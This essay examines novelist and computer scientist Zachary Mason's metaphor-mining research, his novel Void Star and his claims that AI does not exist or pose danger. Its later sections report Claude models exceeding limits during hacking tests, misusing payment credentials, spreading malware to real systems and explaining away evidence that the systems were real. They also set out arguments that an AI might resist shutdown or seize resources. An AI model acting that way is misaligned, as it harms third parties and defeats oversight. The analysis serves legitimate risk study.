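# Zachary Mason on alien machine minds and the limits of understanding AI

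## Mason's research and early view of AI, 2002 to 2010

Zachary Mason is an American computer scientist and novelist. His second novel, *Void Star* (2017), is about artificial intelligences so unlike people that hardly anyone can tell what they think. Real software can have a milder form of this problem, called opacity, in which a program gives useful results but nobody can follow how it reached them. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained AI model in terms people can understand. The novel takes opacity to an extreme, but Mason's remarks on real AI start from the position that AI did not exist. His early research and a 2010 interview help explain what he meant.

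Mason earned a doctorate in computer science at Brandeis University with a 2002 thesis on finding metaphors by computer. He then worked at Amazon, and by 2017, as the local news site Berkeleyside reported, he was vice president of research and development at Intellus Learning, an education software company. He also wrote fiction during these years. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Mason, Zachary* lists *The Lost Books of the Odyssey* (2007, revised 2010), which reworks Homer, then *Void Star* and *Metamorphica*, which reworks Ovid. A fourth book, *Fabrications*, a collection of 15 stories with AI narrators, came out on December 1, 2026. In Literary Hub's *Zachary Mason on Writing In the Voice of AI* (2026), Mason said it took 15 years and grew out of a failed attempt to write the mythology of AIs.

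### How CorMet looks for metaphors

The thesis led to a journal article, *CorMet* (Mason, 2004), about a program of that name that searches for conventional metaphors, the kind so common that speakers barely notice them, as when money "flows" or a virus "attacks". The linguist George Lakoff had argued that some such metaphors are everywhere in language, have a definite structure and matter to thought. They carry structure from a source to a target. In "money is a liquid", liquids are the source and money is the target. Most earlier metaphor programs depended on knowledge that researchers had entered by hand, and they worked on a few examples. CorMet's one ready-made resource was WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of categories (a tower is a structure, for instance), and it took the rest from the web.

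A user gives CorMet two subjects to compare, each as a short list of keywords. The list for finance included *stocks*, *bonds* and *inflation*. To represent liquids, Mason chose laboratory work, with keywords such as *beaker* and *precipitate*, because pages about liquids themselves tended to be highly technical. CorMet searches Google for random combinations of two to five keywords and fetches up to 3,000 of the results. Mason checked samples by hand and found that about three-quarters of the pages were relevant, so CorMet also processed many irrelevant ones.

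The program next picks out the verbs typical of each subject. A verb qualifies if it is at least twice as frequent in the subject's pages as in general English, and at least one and a half times as frequent as in the pages on the other subject. *Pour*, for example, is 23 times as frequent in laboratory text as in general English, but it is also 3 times as frequent in financial text, because people who write about finance often mention pouring money into things. Under the first condition alone, it would count as typical of both subjects. The second condition assigns it only to the laboratory, where it is nearly eight times as common as in financial text.

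CorMet then parses the sentences and learns what kinds of noun each verb takes. Linguists call this a verb's selectional preference: the object of *pour* is generally a liquid. To measure it, Mason borrowed a formula from Philip Resnik's 1993 thesis, which scores how choosy a "slot" is, a slot being a position such as the subject or object of a particular verb:

S(p) = Σ_c P(c | p) × log ( P(c | p) / P(c) )

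Here p is the slot and c runs over the categories in WordNet. P(c) is the chance that any noun belongs to category c, and P(c | p) is the chance that a noun filling the slot does. For each category, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of the second chance to the first and weights it by how often the category appears in the slot. It then adds up the results. A slot that takes nouns in the same proportions as the language at large scores zero. If liquids were one noun in a hundred overall but half of all objects of *pour* (invented figures), and all other nouns were treated as one category, the slot would score about 2.3 bits, using base-2 logarithms. A verb like *exist*, which takes almost anything as its subject, scores low. Dividing one category's term by the total gives that category's share of the preference, which is how the program identifies liquids as the preferred object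 of *pour*.

The raw preferences were too fine-grained. In military text, the object of *assault* had a strong preference for fortifications over social groups, while the object of *attack* had the opposite preference, although the two verbs mean much the same. WordNet also had no single category for all liquids. CorMet therefore groups categories that behave alike into clusters, 54 for the laboratory and 67 for finance, and compares the clusters.

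A verb can be used with different subjects in two fields without any metaphor. In Mason's made-up example, the people who *sit* in laboratory documents are chemists and those who *sit* in financial documents are investment bankers. To find metaphors, CorMet looks for language that has moved in one direction between fields. It takes verbs associated with liquids in laboratory text, such as *pour*, *flow* and *freeze*, and measures how strongly they are associated with money in financial text. Then it runs the comparison backwards with *spend*, *invest* and *tax*, which are associated with money in finance and nothing in particular in the laboratory. Mason called the difference between the two measurements polarity. It is zero for the chemists and bankers. It is large for liquids and money because the language of liquids has moved into finance, while the language of money has not moved into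 the laboratory.

### What the program found

CorMet compared the 20 most prominent clusters on each side, or 400 pairs, and ranked the mapping from liquids to income first, with a score of 0.56. The score combines three factors, each expressed as a fraction of the largest value for the subject. Polarity counts for half. The number of verb patterns that support the mapping counts for a quarter, as does the number of other strong mappings that occur with it. CorMet includes this last factor because conventional metaphors tend to come in systems. For example, "Capital flowed into the new company" treats the money as a liquid and the company as a container. Mason acknowledged that the weights were guesses that gave reasonable results, and that the score should not be read as a probability.

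The second-highest-scoring mapping, from liquids to institutions, was a mistake. It scored 0.55, only 0.01 below the metaphor Mason was looking for. The program had failed to distinguish the role of the subject in "The company dissolved" from its role in "The acid dissolved the compound". Mason had not been looking for the next mapping, from liquids to information at 0.54, but it made sense because people do speak of information flowing.

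CorMet can list the phrases behind each result, so a person can trace how it reached the result and judge whether it has found something. For the mapping from liquids to income, it listed investors pouring cash, profits evaporating, stocks melting and stakes dissolving. In a second run, from war to medicine, it matched military units to parts of the body with a score of 0.95. It also matched fortifications to drugs, an error that Mason attributed to the software's tendency to confuse subjects with objects. CorMet was about as transparent as a program of its kind could be, but it could not interpret the phrases itself. Mason built it to discover broad mappings, and it could not reliably recognize individual metaphorical sentences.

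Mason tested CorMet on metaphors from the Master Metaphor List, a catalog that Lakoff, Jane Espenson and Alan Schwartz compiled by hand in 1991. Only about a fifth of its entries link two concrete subjects, as CorMet required. The program found reasonable mappings for 10 of the 13 metaphors Mason tried, or 77%, a number he said "must not be taken too seriously" because the test was small and the judging subjective. He counted "love is war" among the ten without comment, although its mapping runs the wrong way, from feelings to military units. Some of the others are weak, such as "people are containers for emotions," which scored 0.13.

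The misses were "theories are fortifications", "bodies are buildings" and "machines are people". Mason blamed the first two on bad source material. Many of the pages meant to cover architecture dealt with zoning and building policy, and many of those meant to cover theory were calls for papers.

A program that finds metaphors everywhere would also do well on such a test, so Mason ran CorMet on six arbitrary pairs of subjects, including medicine and plants, finance and the body, and society and journeys. All six scored zero. Mason found the lack of false positives encouraging but noted that the result could equally count against the program. One of the pairs was medicine and society, and English speakers do say that societies sicken, die or heal. Another pair, laboratory work and theory, used the same poor collection of theory pages that had spoiled one of the 13 cases, so its zero is weak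 evidence either way.

### "There isn't any": the 2010 interview

Mason's commercial work used similar methods. Patent Leaderboard's *Zachary Mason* lists six patents under his name, two of them at Amazon. *Processes for assessing user affinities for particular item categories* (Mason, 2011), a patent application that continues one from October 2003, describes a way to recommend products. Each time a shopper selects an item, the system awards points, perhaps 10 for a purchase and 1 for a view, and splits them equally among the item's categories. It then compares the shopper's totals with those of all shoppers, for example by relative entropy, the measure CorMet used for verbs. The comparison reveals a liking for an unpopular category that a list of bestsellers would hide.

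Mason then turned to search advertising. *Keyword characterization and application* (Mason, 2006) proposed describing a search term by the pages a search engine returns for it. Software would count the short runs of words on those pages, compare the counts with ordinary text, and treat two terms with similar profiles as similar, which would help advertisers find terms worth bidding on. Neither this system nor the earlier one has to represent what a word means or why a shopper wants something.

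By 2010 Mason thought such software understood little. In an interview that year in BLDGBLOG's *The World as a Hieroglyph of Spatial Relationships Yet to be Interpreted*, the interviewer asked what it meant to be an AI researcher. Mason replied that the first thing to notice about AI "is that there isn't any". He said people knew little more about the computational character of cognition than they had in 1950. Mason was using the term strictly, for a machine that thinks and understands, as opposed to software that finds statistical patterns. CorMet was AI only in the looser sense that most people use.

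The interviewer suggested text mining, in which software searches huge numbers of documents for words and phrases. Mason granted that the results could be impressive and that Google worked well. But he said the programs only manipulated text statistically, with "no actual comprehension", and would never cross "a hard boundary" without "a full-fledged model of cognition". He meant, roughly, an account of thinking precise enough to run as a program, which nobody had worked out how to make. According to BLDGBLOG, he also dismissed as marketing the claim that algorithms understand text. He thought most people in the business tacitly knew better, though some Google employees had struck him as guilty of hubris.

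Mason makes two claims here, and they need different evidence. The first is that text-mining programs do not understand what they process. Strong performance could not refute this, because Mason had already allowed that such programs can appear intelligent. The second is a prediction that these programs can only get so far, which language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language) would later test. Mason named no task that was beyond such programs, so it is hard to say what would count as exceeding the limit. He also gave no argument that a program without a model of cognition must stop improving. The closest he came was his view that the field had made no real progress in sixty years.

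Mason's views in the interview may owe something to CorMet, though he did not mention the program there and the connection is an inference. His description of text mining fits it well. CorMet had no idea what money or a liquid is, yet it worked out that English treats money as a liquid. It also mistook the winding-up of a company for chemistry. Building such a program would have given Mason good reason to distinguish finding a pattern from understanding it. The 2004 article is much less gloomy than the interview, however. Mason conceded there that CorMet was "far from being able to recognize metaphoric language in general", but called it a step toward a system that could interpret metaphor, and suggested that cleaner source material would improve its accuracy. He did not suggest in the article that such work would reach a fundamental limit, so if it did contribute to his later pessimism,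 something else must have strengthened that view.

Mason did describe another experiment to BLDGBLOG. He had once written a program to put the chapters of *The Lost Books of the Odyssey* in order. Each chapter was labeled with a few themes, such as revenge or time, and the program searched for the sequence in which neighboring chapters shared the most themes. This result disappointed him too. He realized he also wanted to follow other rules, some of which he could not formalize, and he arranged the book by hand.

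Mason still thought AI was worth researching, and he saw new computational models of perception and language as a promising path. He expected machines to have trouble with the physical world. A drone does well in an empty sky, where there is little to hit, but crossing a room full of furniture in changing light is far harder. He was particularly interested in design, which he considered a "sweet spot" because it is a rich subject that requires fairly little background knowledge. A design program would need models of artifacts and of how people interpret them. Design was also one of the jobs he had given the AIs in *Void Star*, a novel he was then writing, in which they are intelligent but so foreign that people can't really talk to them.

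## The unreadable machines of Void Star, 2010 to 2017

In the 2010 interview, Mason described the world of *Void Star*, fragments of which he had already sent to BLDGBLOG. The AIs write most of the world's software, so fast that the amount of code grows by many orders of magnitude, "but nobody knows how it works". Programmers spend less time writing code than trying to reach an understanding with the AIs. The AIs also design buildings. One might consider the light and sound at every spot in a building, at every time of day and on every day of the year, and plan how a visitor's experience in one place relates to the next. Construction robots then carry the design down almost to the scale of molecules, whereas in today's buildings, Mason said, "a girder is just a girder".

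Mason meant some of this as a forecast. In an interview with Adam Morgan, *Artificial Intelligence & Climate Change* (Morgan, 2017), he said real AI would go "kind of like" the book. Software could not yet understand language or generate designs, but he suspected it would fairly soon, and that AIs would then write most of the world's software.

To explain what these AIs were like, Mason compared them to the ocean in *Solaris*, a 1961 novel by the Polish writer Stanislaw Lem. The ocean covers a planet and seems to think. He returned to the comparison in *What Fiction Gets Wrong About AI* (Mason, 2017), an essay for his publisher. Lem's ocean appears to have goals. Structures form and dissolve on its surface, and generations of scientists waste their careers trying and failing to explain them. The scientists occasionally make out part of what the ocean is doing, but humans and ocean have "no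 shared frame of reference", meaning they lack the common concepts and concerns that two minds need before either can understand the other.

Mason argued in the essay that most fiction about AI follows one of two plots, which he called Frankenstein and Pinocchio. In the Frankenstein plot, the machine turns on people, as Skynet does in the *Terminator* films. In the Pinocchio plot, it longs to be human, as the android Data does in *Star Trek*. He had used both names by 2014, in an interview with *Pleiades* magazine that Britta Böhler quotes in *Memory Problems*, her review of the novel for Open Letters Monthly. He said then that Lem and William Gibson, who wrote *Neuromancer*, were pretty much the only interesting writers on AI. He objected to the two plots because he thought people value their own humanity and so assume that any other mind must envy or copy it.

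### Three kinds of opacity

Mason's AIs are hard to understand for several reasons, which he did not separate. One is that they and humans lack a shared frame of reference. Lem's scientists have plenty of data about the ocean but lack the concepts to make sense of it. In *Void Star*, in a speech that Böhler quotes, a character says people will never communicate properly with AIs. The character explains that humans are primates whose thoughts took shape around living on Earth and passing on their genes, and that the AIs have nothing to do with either. Earthly matters are as counterintuitive to the AIs "as tensor algebra is to us", and some do not even know about time.

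The speaker concludes that there is no common ground "and there never will be". The comparison with tensor algebra, an abstract branch of mathematics, does not support so strong a conclusion, because many people learn tensor algebra even though they find it counterintuitive. The comparison would suggest that understanding an AI is possible but takes long training and feels unnatural.

Size is another reason. Someone could know every word of a programming language and still be unable to follow billions of lines of it, even if a person had written them all. More readers or better tools would help with size, whereas Lem's scientists gain little from more observations. People can also use what the AIs design without understanding it. A visitor can hear that a concert hall sounds good without knowing why the AI curved the ceiling. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction connects the problem in *Void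 Star* to a decision to let AIs design their own improved successors. After that decision, people no longer make the choices that need explaining.

The AIs may also want different things from people. Mason wrote in the essay that although a crow lived in a tree in his backyard, he had no wish to make nests or harass hawks. He was arguing that an AI would not pick up human ambitions such as military power just by being near humans. But Mason could say what the crow wanted, so his example also shows that goals can be foreign and still easy to understand. The same is true of some AIs in the novel. Charley Locke's 2017 profile of Mason for *WIRED*, available as GotchaMobi's *‘Void Star’*, mentions one goal of preserving humankind as caretakers for technology and another of dismantling complex systems.

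These reasons can hold independently of each other in real systems too. Someone could accept that AIs will write more code than anyone can check and still doubt that their thinking lies beyond human concepts.

### Would an AI prefer number theory?

Mason expected AIs to differ from people because their origins would differ. He wrote that human emotion looks from a distance like "an evolved set of behavioral heuristics", or rules of thumb that natural selection built in. An AI would not inherit these, and it would also lack the long practice with the physical world that evolution gave animals. In 2017 AI systems could recognize faces and cats but had "a miserable time" trying to understand photographs. Mason thought abstract subjects would probably come more naturally to a mind that had not evolved in the physical world. He guessed that it would rather spend a few billion years on number theory,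 the study of whole numbers, than pursue political power.

This argument moves from what an AI would be good at to what it would want. The part about ability has held up well. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score in the leading contest for high-school students. Number theory is one of the contest's four regular subjects.

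It is less clear that AI became good at mathematics for Mason's reason. He pictured a mind with little connection to the human world, but today's models learned largely from human writing, including human mathematics. The same training taught them to discuss emotion and politics fluently. Computers can also check many mathematical answers and proofs, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. A model could therefore excel at number theory even if the physical world is no more alien to it than other subjects.

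The step from ability to preference is weaker, since a pocket calculator is good at arithmetic but has no desire to do it. Mason's own premise that people want things because evolution gave them drives makes the step harder to defend, because a mind that did not evolve would need another source for any want, whether for number theory or for power. Training might supply one, but then the AI's tastes would depend on how its developers trained it, and Mason gave no reason to think that their training would lead it to prefer number theory.

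Mason does not think today's AI systems have preferences. In *Zachary Mason's Book Notes music playlist for his story collection Fabrications* (largeheartedboy, December 3, 2026), he recommended Steve Reich's *Music for 18 Musicians*, which he said mathematicians tend to like. He imagined that AIs would like it too, once there are some that "could meaningfully be said to have preferences". He granted that AI was "actually working, kind of", and said this was probably a turning point on the order of the Renaissance. But he distinguished future "artificial minds" from current systems, which he called "statistical models of the Internet cajoled and prodded in various ways". If he is right, nobody can yet test his guess about what an AI would choose to think about, and the success of current systems in mathematics is not evidence for or against it.

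The novel follows the same reasoning as the essay. Its most powerful AI calls itself a mathematician. According to Publishers Weekly, it hijacks people with memory implants so that they can interpret the physical world for it. People also need help to understand the AIs.

### Irina and the glyphs

Irina Sunden is the character who helps people understand AIs. In the opening chapters, published online as *Excerpt from 'Void Star'* (Mason, 2017), she lists her profession on a customs card as "computational translator". An implant behind her forehead gives her perfect memory and lets her connect to computers. Only a few dozen people ever received this kind of implant, and fewer than ten still have one. Morgan asked Mason whether he had spent much time talking to AIs as Irina does. Mason said he would do anything to, but he lacked her abilities and "there are no AIs to commune with".

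Irina takes a robot taxi from the airport, and a cartoon librarian appears on a screen and beams at her. Irina's business is "the inner lives of AIs", so she knows that the librarian, like other software that chats like a person, has almost no inner life, and she dismisses it. The AIs that do have inner lives cannot chat. Mason had made a similar distinction in 2010, when he said that text-mining programs could appear intelligent without comprehending anything.

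The more capable AIs appear to Irina as glyphs. Matt Hilliard, a software engineer who reviewed the novel for Strange Horizons, quotes a passage in which she examines an AI that is giving trouble. She watches static on her phone and adjusts the filters until the AI's thoughts appear as a dully glowing nebula full of storms. When she zooms in, the surface turns into intricate glyphs that flow across the screen in waves. They make her think of rain over miles of ocean, ideograms in a black hole's gravity and fraying strands of DNA. Then she remembers that "language won't suffice here".

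The passage is curious coming from a writer whose thesis was about metaphor. CorMet could map liquids onto money because it had text about both, whereas Irina's comparisons give the reader only the familiar side. They convey how the glyphs look and how strange she finds them, but not what the AI is thinking. Hilliard wanted to know what the filters were filtering and why the thoughts took the form of glyphs, and he found few if any answers in the book. He also pointed out that even if language fails Irina, a novel can communicate with its readers only through language.

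The title comes from the programming languages C and C++, where a pointer is a variable that holds the address of something in the computer's memory. The pointer's type determines how the program reads the data there. A pointer of type void*, pronounced "void star", holds an address but leaves the type of data unspecified. The programmer has to supply a type before the program can read the data, and that type affects the value it reads. For example, the four bytes that usually represent the decimal number 1.0 become 1,065,353,216 if the program reads them as a whole number.

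Willamette Week's *Zachary Mason Writes Science Fiction the Way Proust Writes Romance* (2017) says the term "void star" points to an undefined location in memory, and Locke's profile on GotchaMobi says it refers to the unknown. Both are slightly off, because a program can have the exact location and lack only the right way to read what is there. Irina is in a similar position with the glyphs, whether or not Mason intended the parallel.

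Mason told Berkeleyside that he spent three or four years on one chapter, in which Irina communes with an AI. He also said that none of the viewpoint characters "ever really see all of" the plot, and that the text barely allows a reader to infer some of what happens. In the essay, however, he wrote that one character does get access to all the information, but "she doesn't last long" afterwards. He thought a neat explanation would make the story feel like a contrived riddle, and that people seldom know everything going on around them.

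The hidden plot and the unreadable AIs create a similar mood, but a patient reader could work out only the plot. Mason said that all the information needed to do so is in the book, scattered across its 77 chapters. He never explains in the book what the glyphs mean, so readers can't translate them into thoughts.

### The trouble with the ending

Hilliard thought the novel abandoned its best idea at the end. He wrote in Strange Horizons that its unknowable AI was the most unusual thing in it, but that the novel explains what has happened only by "anthropomorphizing two different AIs" and letting them communicate with human characters. Böhler quotes part of one such scene in Open Letters Monthly. Thales, another character with an implant, speeds up Irina's implant to put her on "something like equal terms" with the powerful AI. When she asks the AI who it is, it answers, "I'm a mathematician,"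 and steps toward her.

The conversation depends on common ground between Irina and the AI, which contradicts an earlier speech's claim that people and AIs would never have any. Mason has a partial defense, since Irina has changed in order to meet the AI and the figure that steps forward could be her implant's way of presenting something much stranger. But readers still get a villain who answers a question in English.

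PopMatters' *‘Void Star’ Stands Out As Unique and Accomplished Sci-fi* is more favorable about the ending, praising it for leaving most of the book's ethical and conceptual problems open. The two reviews are compatible, because a novel can have its AIs explain the plot and still leave open whether people could understand a real AI.

Hilliard's objection is serious for a thriller, in which the villain needs a plan that readers can eventually follow. Mason could have made the plan clear and kept the thinking behind it obscure. Once the AI explains itself in conversation, it starts to resemble the machines he had complained about. Böhler called it malicious and described the story as a familiar struggle between man and machine. Willamette Week called it "rogue", the word Mason had used to sum up the Frankenstein plot. According to Locke, Mason thought the villains were instead the people who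 misuse AI for human ends. Lem avoided the problem in *Solaris* by making the story about the scientists' failure to understand the ocean, so the ocean never has to explain anything.

Other writers face the same difficulty. *The Alien, the Artificial, and the Extended*, a chapter on how science fiction depicts other minds, notes that writers have to start from human experience and asks whether familiar language is enough to describe such minds. This limit on storytelling would exist even if real AIs turned out to be easy to understand.

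Mason ran into the same problem again with *Fabrications*. He first planned a mythology of AIs roughly parallel to Lem's *Cyberiad*, but he told Literary Hub that the book he finally published was only "peripherally connected to the original premise". Its AIs tell their own stories, and they seem much easier to understand than the ones in *Void Star*. The publisher, Grove Atlantic, calls them "benevolent by design, literal by nature" on its page for *Fabrications* (2026). One of them reassures a woman with dementia, and another keeps cloning its dead owner over the centuries.

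## What Mason said in 2017 about real AI and its dangers

While promoting a novel featuring powerful AIs, Mason repeatedly told interviewers that AI did not exist. In May 2017 Berkeleyside asked him what people most often get wrong about AI. "They think that it exists at all, which it doesn't," he said. He granted that developers had made plenty of "cool applications" that they called artificial intelligence, but he thought these had "nothing to do with how the mind works". He had used the term in the same strict sense in 2010, when he dismissed text mining. In his 2017 essay on AI in fiction, Mason wrote that the field lacked "models of the algorithmic character of thought". He did not expect neuroscientists to develop them soon. He told Berkeleyside that they could study large regions of the brain or particular neurons, but that nobody really knew how the brain as a whole processes information.

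He told Morgan that AI was "about where physics was in 1500". Some people in 1500 were onto something, he said, while important men at major universities were studying the humors, the bodily fluids that supposedly governed health. Mason probably did not mean the comparison literally, which would put AI almost two centuries from a proper theory, since Isaac Newton published his laws of motion in 1687. He found the state of AI exciting because "nobody really knows anything about it".

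### Algorithms from the 1950s

In the essay, Mason wrote that there had been "very close to zero progress" toward AI. He admitted that pattern recognition had produced some very good results, but said they relied on algorithms from the 1950s "with a fresh coat of paint", plus far more computing power and data. He made no exception for AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

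Mason did not say which algorithms he meant. One likely candidate is the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and adjusts the weights when it gets an answer wrong. Modern networks still learn by adjusting weights to reduce errors. AlphaGo also improved by playing against itself, as Arthur Samuel's checkers program had done in the 1950s. But even in 2017, Mason was leaving out a good deal. The perceptron had only one layer of adjustable weights, and the standard method for training networks with many layers did not become widely known until the 1980s.

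His timing was also unlucky. In June 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the switch from older designs to the Transformer "made a huge difference", and the advantage grows with more computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms overall improve about sixfold a year, so developers could reach the same level of ability each year with about a sixth of the computation needed the year before. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around that time, leading companies turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever works.

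In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude language models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and Kaplan noted that these included some of the most capable models of their time. If he is right, more computing power and data cannot explain most of that growth.

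Mason was wrong about how much algorithms would matter, but he could still defend part of his claim. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new algorithms help only in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, a design that uses only part of the network for each input is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. In such a case, it makes little sense to attribute the gain to either the algorithm or the computing power alone. Algorithmic progress in Kaplan's sense also means getting more ability out of each operation. Engineers can do that without any theory of how thinking works, so Mason's complaint that this theory is missing still holds.

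### Two forecasts that conflict

Mason gave two rather different forecasts in 2017. He told Morgan that software would understand language "fairly soon" and that AIs would then take over most programming and most industrial design. But he told Berkeleyside, "I don't see any radical, qualitative advances coming." He did expect self-driving cars to become ubiquitous and recommendation systems to get better at extracting value from people's attention.

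The two can be partly reconciled, because Berkeleyside had asked about consumers' lives, and AIs could take over a lot of programming without most consumers noticing. But a machine that understood language would be a radical advance for anyone with a phone. It is also hard to see how such a machine could arrive "fairly soon" if real AI was "as far away as ever", as Mason wrote in the essay.

The forecast he gave Morgan has proved much more accurate. By December 2026 language models hold conversations, translate, and write working programs, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes an analysis of the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.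 The share of working days on which Codex contributors added code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to mid-2026. However, AI companies are unusually keen users of their own products, so their experience does not show that AI writes most of the world's software, let alone that it does most industrial design.

Mason expected software to understand language first and AIs to write most software afterwards. He now calls language models statistical models of the Internet, which suggests he does not think they understand much. Either AI has taken over a great deal of programming without the understanding he thought it would need, or the models understand more than he thinks.

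The Berkeleyside forecast was mostly wrong. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five and a half years after the interview. It could discuss almost anything in plain language, which was a qualitative change for ordinary users. Mason gave no date for his prediction that self-driving cars would become ubiquitous, so it may still come true.

### The distant server farm

In the essay, Mason also argued against worrying about AI. He wrote that speculating about its dangers makes a person feel "agreeably imperiled", but that everything he had seen on the subject was "more or less bosh". His first two reasons were that AIs did not exist and that the field had made almost no progress. These reasons show at most that the danger is far off, and they weaken as AI improves. His other arguments would apply even to a real AI.

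Mason thought an AI would not share the human wish for power, just as he did not share the ambitions of the crow in his backyard. He told Locke, in the GotchaMobi profile, that he wouldn't expect an AI "to try to accumulate political or economic power". In the essay he compared the world, as an AI would see it, to the hard drives in a distant server farm. A person probably has no desire to rule those drives. They might be "useful, even necessary" for the person's goals, but they are not obviously desirable in themselves, and most people would rather ignore the problem of running them.

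Critics can object to the words "useful, even necessary". The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals, which an agent wants only because they help it get something else. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists survival, resources, information and better thinking among the usual examples. An AI asked to fetch coffee does not have to enjoy being alive to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee while it is off.

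Bostrom agreed with Mason that people should not project human motives onto machines, but unlike Mason, he concluded that an AI completely indifferent to people could still be a threat to them. One of his examples, an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, is very close to Mason's AI that would rather think about number theory for billions of years. Bostrom argued that such an AI would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources, since more computers would mean more digits, and to get rid of anyone who might stop it.

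The server farm supports Bostrom more than Mason seems to have noticed. Most people can ignore the computers they depend on because somebody else keeps them running and rents them out cheaply. If the owners planned to shut them down, customers would start to care who controlled the machines. A mathematician that needed billions of years of computing time would have to care too, unless it could rely on people to provide that time.

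### Does usefulness lead to power-seeking?

Mason has a better reply available than the one he gave. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse: that power would be useful to an AI, and that it would be rational for the AI to pursue it. The second also depends on what the AI would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives. Gallow says a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he cares more about the time it would take. Much the same reasoning applies to Mason's server farm.

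Gallow tests the second claim by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires nobody knows. A function D gives each way the world might turn out, w, a number that measures how well it would satisfy her. P_A(w) is the probability of w if she chooses act A, and a rational Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, EU, which is the average of D weighted by these probabilities. Suppose that A is seizing the server farm and B is leaving it alone:

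EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ_w [ P_A(w) − P_B(w) ] × D(w)

Sia prefers to seize the farm if the total is positive. Gallow draws the values of D independently and at random from a distribution that is symmetric around some average. Every set of desires that makes the total positive has an equally likely mirror image that makes it negative, with each value just as far on the other side of the average. So in a single choice between these two acts, Sia is as likely to leave the farm alone as to seize it, however useful it might be.

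Gallow did find three biases that do not depend on what Sia wants. She tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, acts that protect her present desires and acts that give her more choices later. To see why more choices matter, suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a free choice among three. If her desires are random, her favorite of the four outcomes is behind the second door three times out of four. Gallow does not think this is a bias toward gaining power or staying alive, although it would favor the same act in some decisions. An AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for a stockpile of resources, because gathering it would delay the delivery.

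A 50% chance of disaster would not be very comforting, though a real AI would usually have more than two options. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to Bostrom's side, concludes that power is an instrumental goal for a wide range of agents in at least some sense, but that we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The idea is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This matters for Mason's AI, which might sensibly ignore a server farm that was hard to seize but take over one that it could seize with almost no effort.

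Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, but he does not expect this of a real AI. He grants that training might make an AI want to do the task it was trained for. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) takes his point further and suggests that arguments about power-seeking may depend on technical assumptions about how a system is built. Mason and Bostrom were both trying to infer an AI's desires from very little information about it. Gallow thinks the question needs "less speculation and more careful empirical work".

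### What happened when models reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, hid evidence of their actions or worked with other models. But it found recklessness, which it defined as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

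The incident that worried Anthropic most involved a model that needed an email account to continue. Registering an account required a phone number, so the model looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials to buy a number. When this failed, it found a free email service. The model sought money only as a means to get the account and did not go on seeking it for its own sake, which fits Mason's view that an AI would not want wealth or power as people do.

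But Mason also seems to have assumed that an AI without political ambitions would leave the world alone. This model went on to upload malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger clues that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. It pursued a goal people had given it with too little regard for anyone in the way, and neither a wish for power nor indifference to the world describes that very well.

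Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulated version of the test, the same model took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. The company warned that these rates are probably inflated because the test was designed to provoke bad behavior. Other people's computers were compromised regardless of how much the models understand or whether they are AI in Mason's strict sense.

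### A faster Turing machine

Mason next argued that intelligence may have a ceiling, since even a "souped-up" Turing machine can never be more than a Turing machine. A Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Given enough time, it can compute anything that an ordinary computer can, and extra tapes or faster parts do not let it compute anything more.

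That is a fact about what a machine can compute given unlimited time, and it puts no useful limit on speed. A computer a billion times faster than another does in one second what takes the slower one about 32 years. If the problem is to stop a cyberattack, the slower machine might as well be unable to solve it. The argument would also rule out large differences in ability between people. If thinking is a kind of computation, as Mason believed, then everybody's thinking falls under the same limit, yet some people are vastly better at mathematics than others. An AI could be far better than all of them without computing anything that a Turing machine can't.

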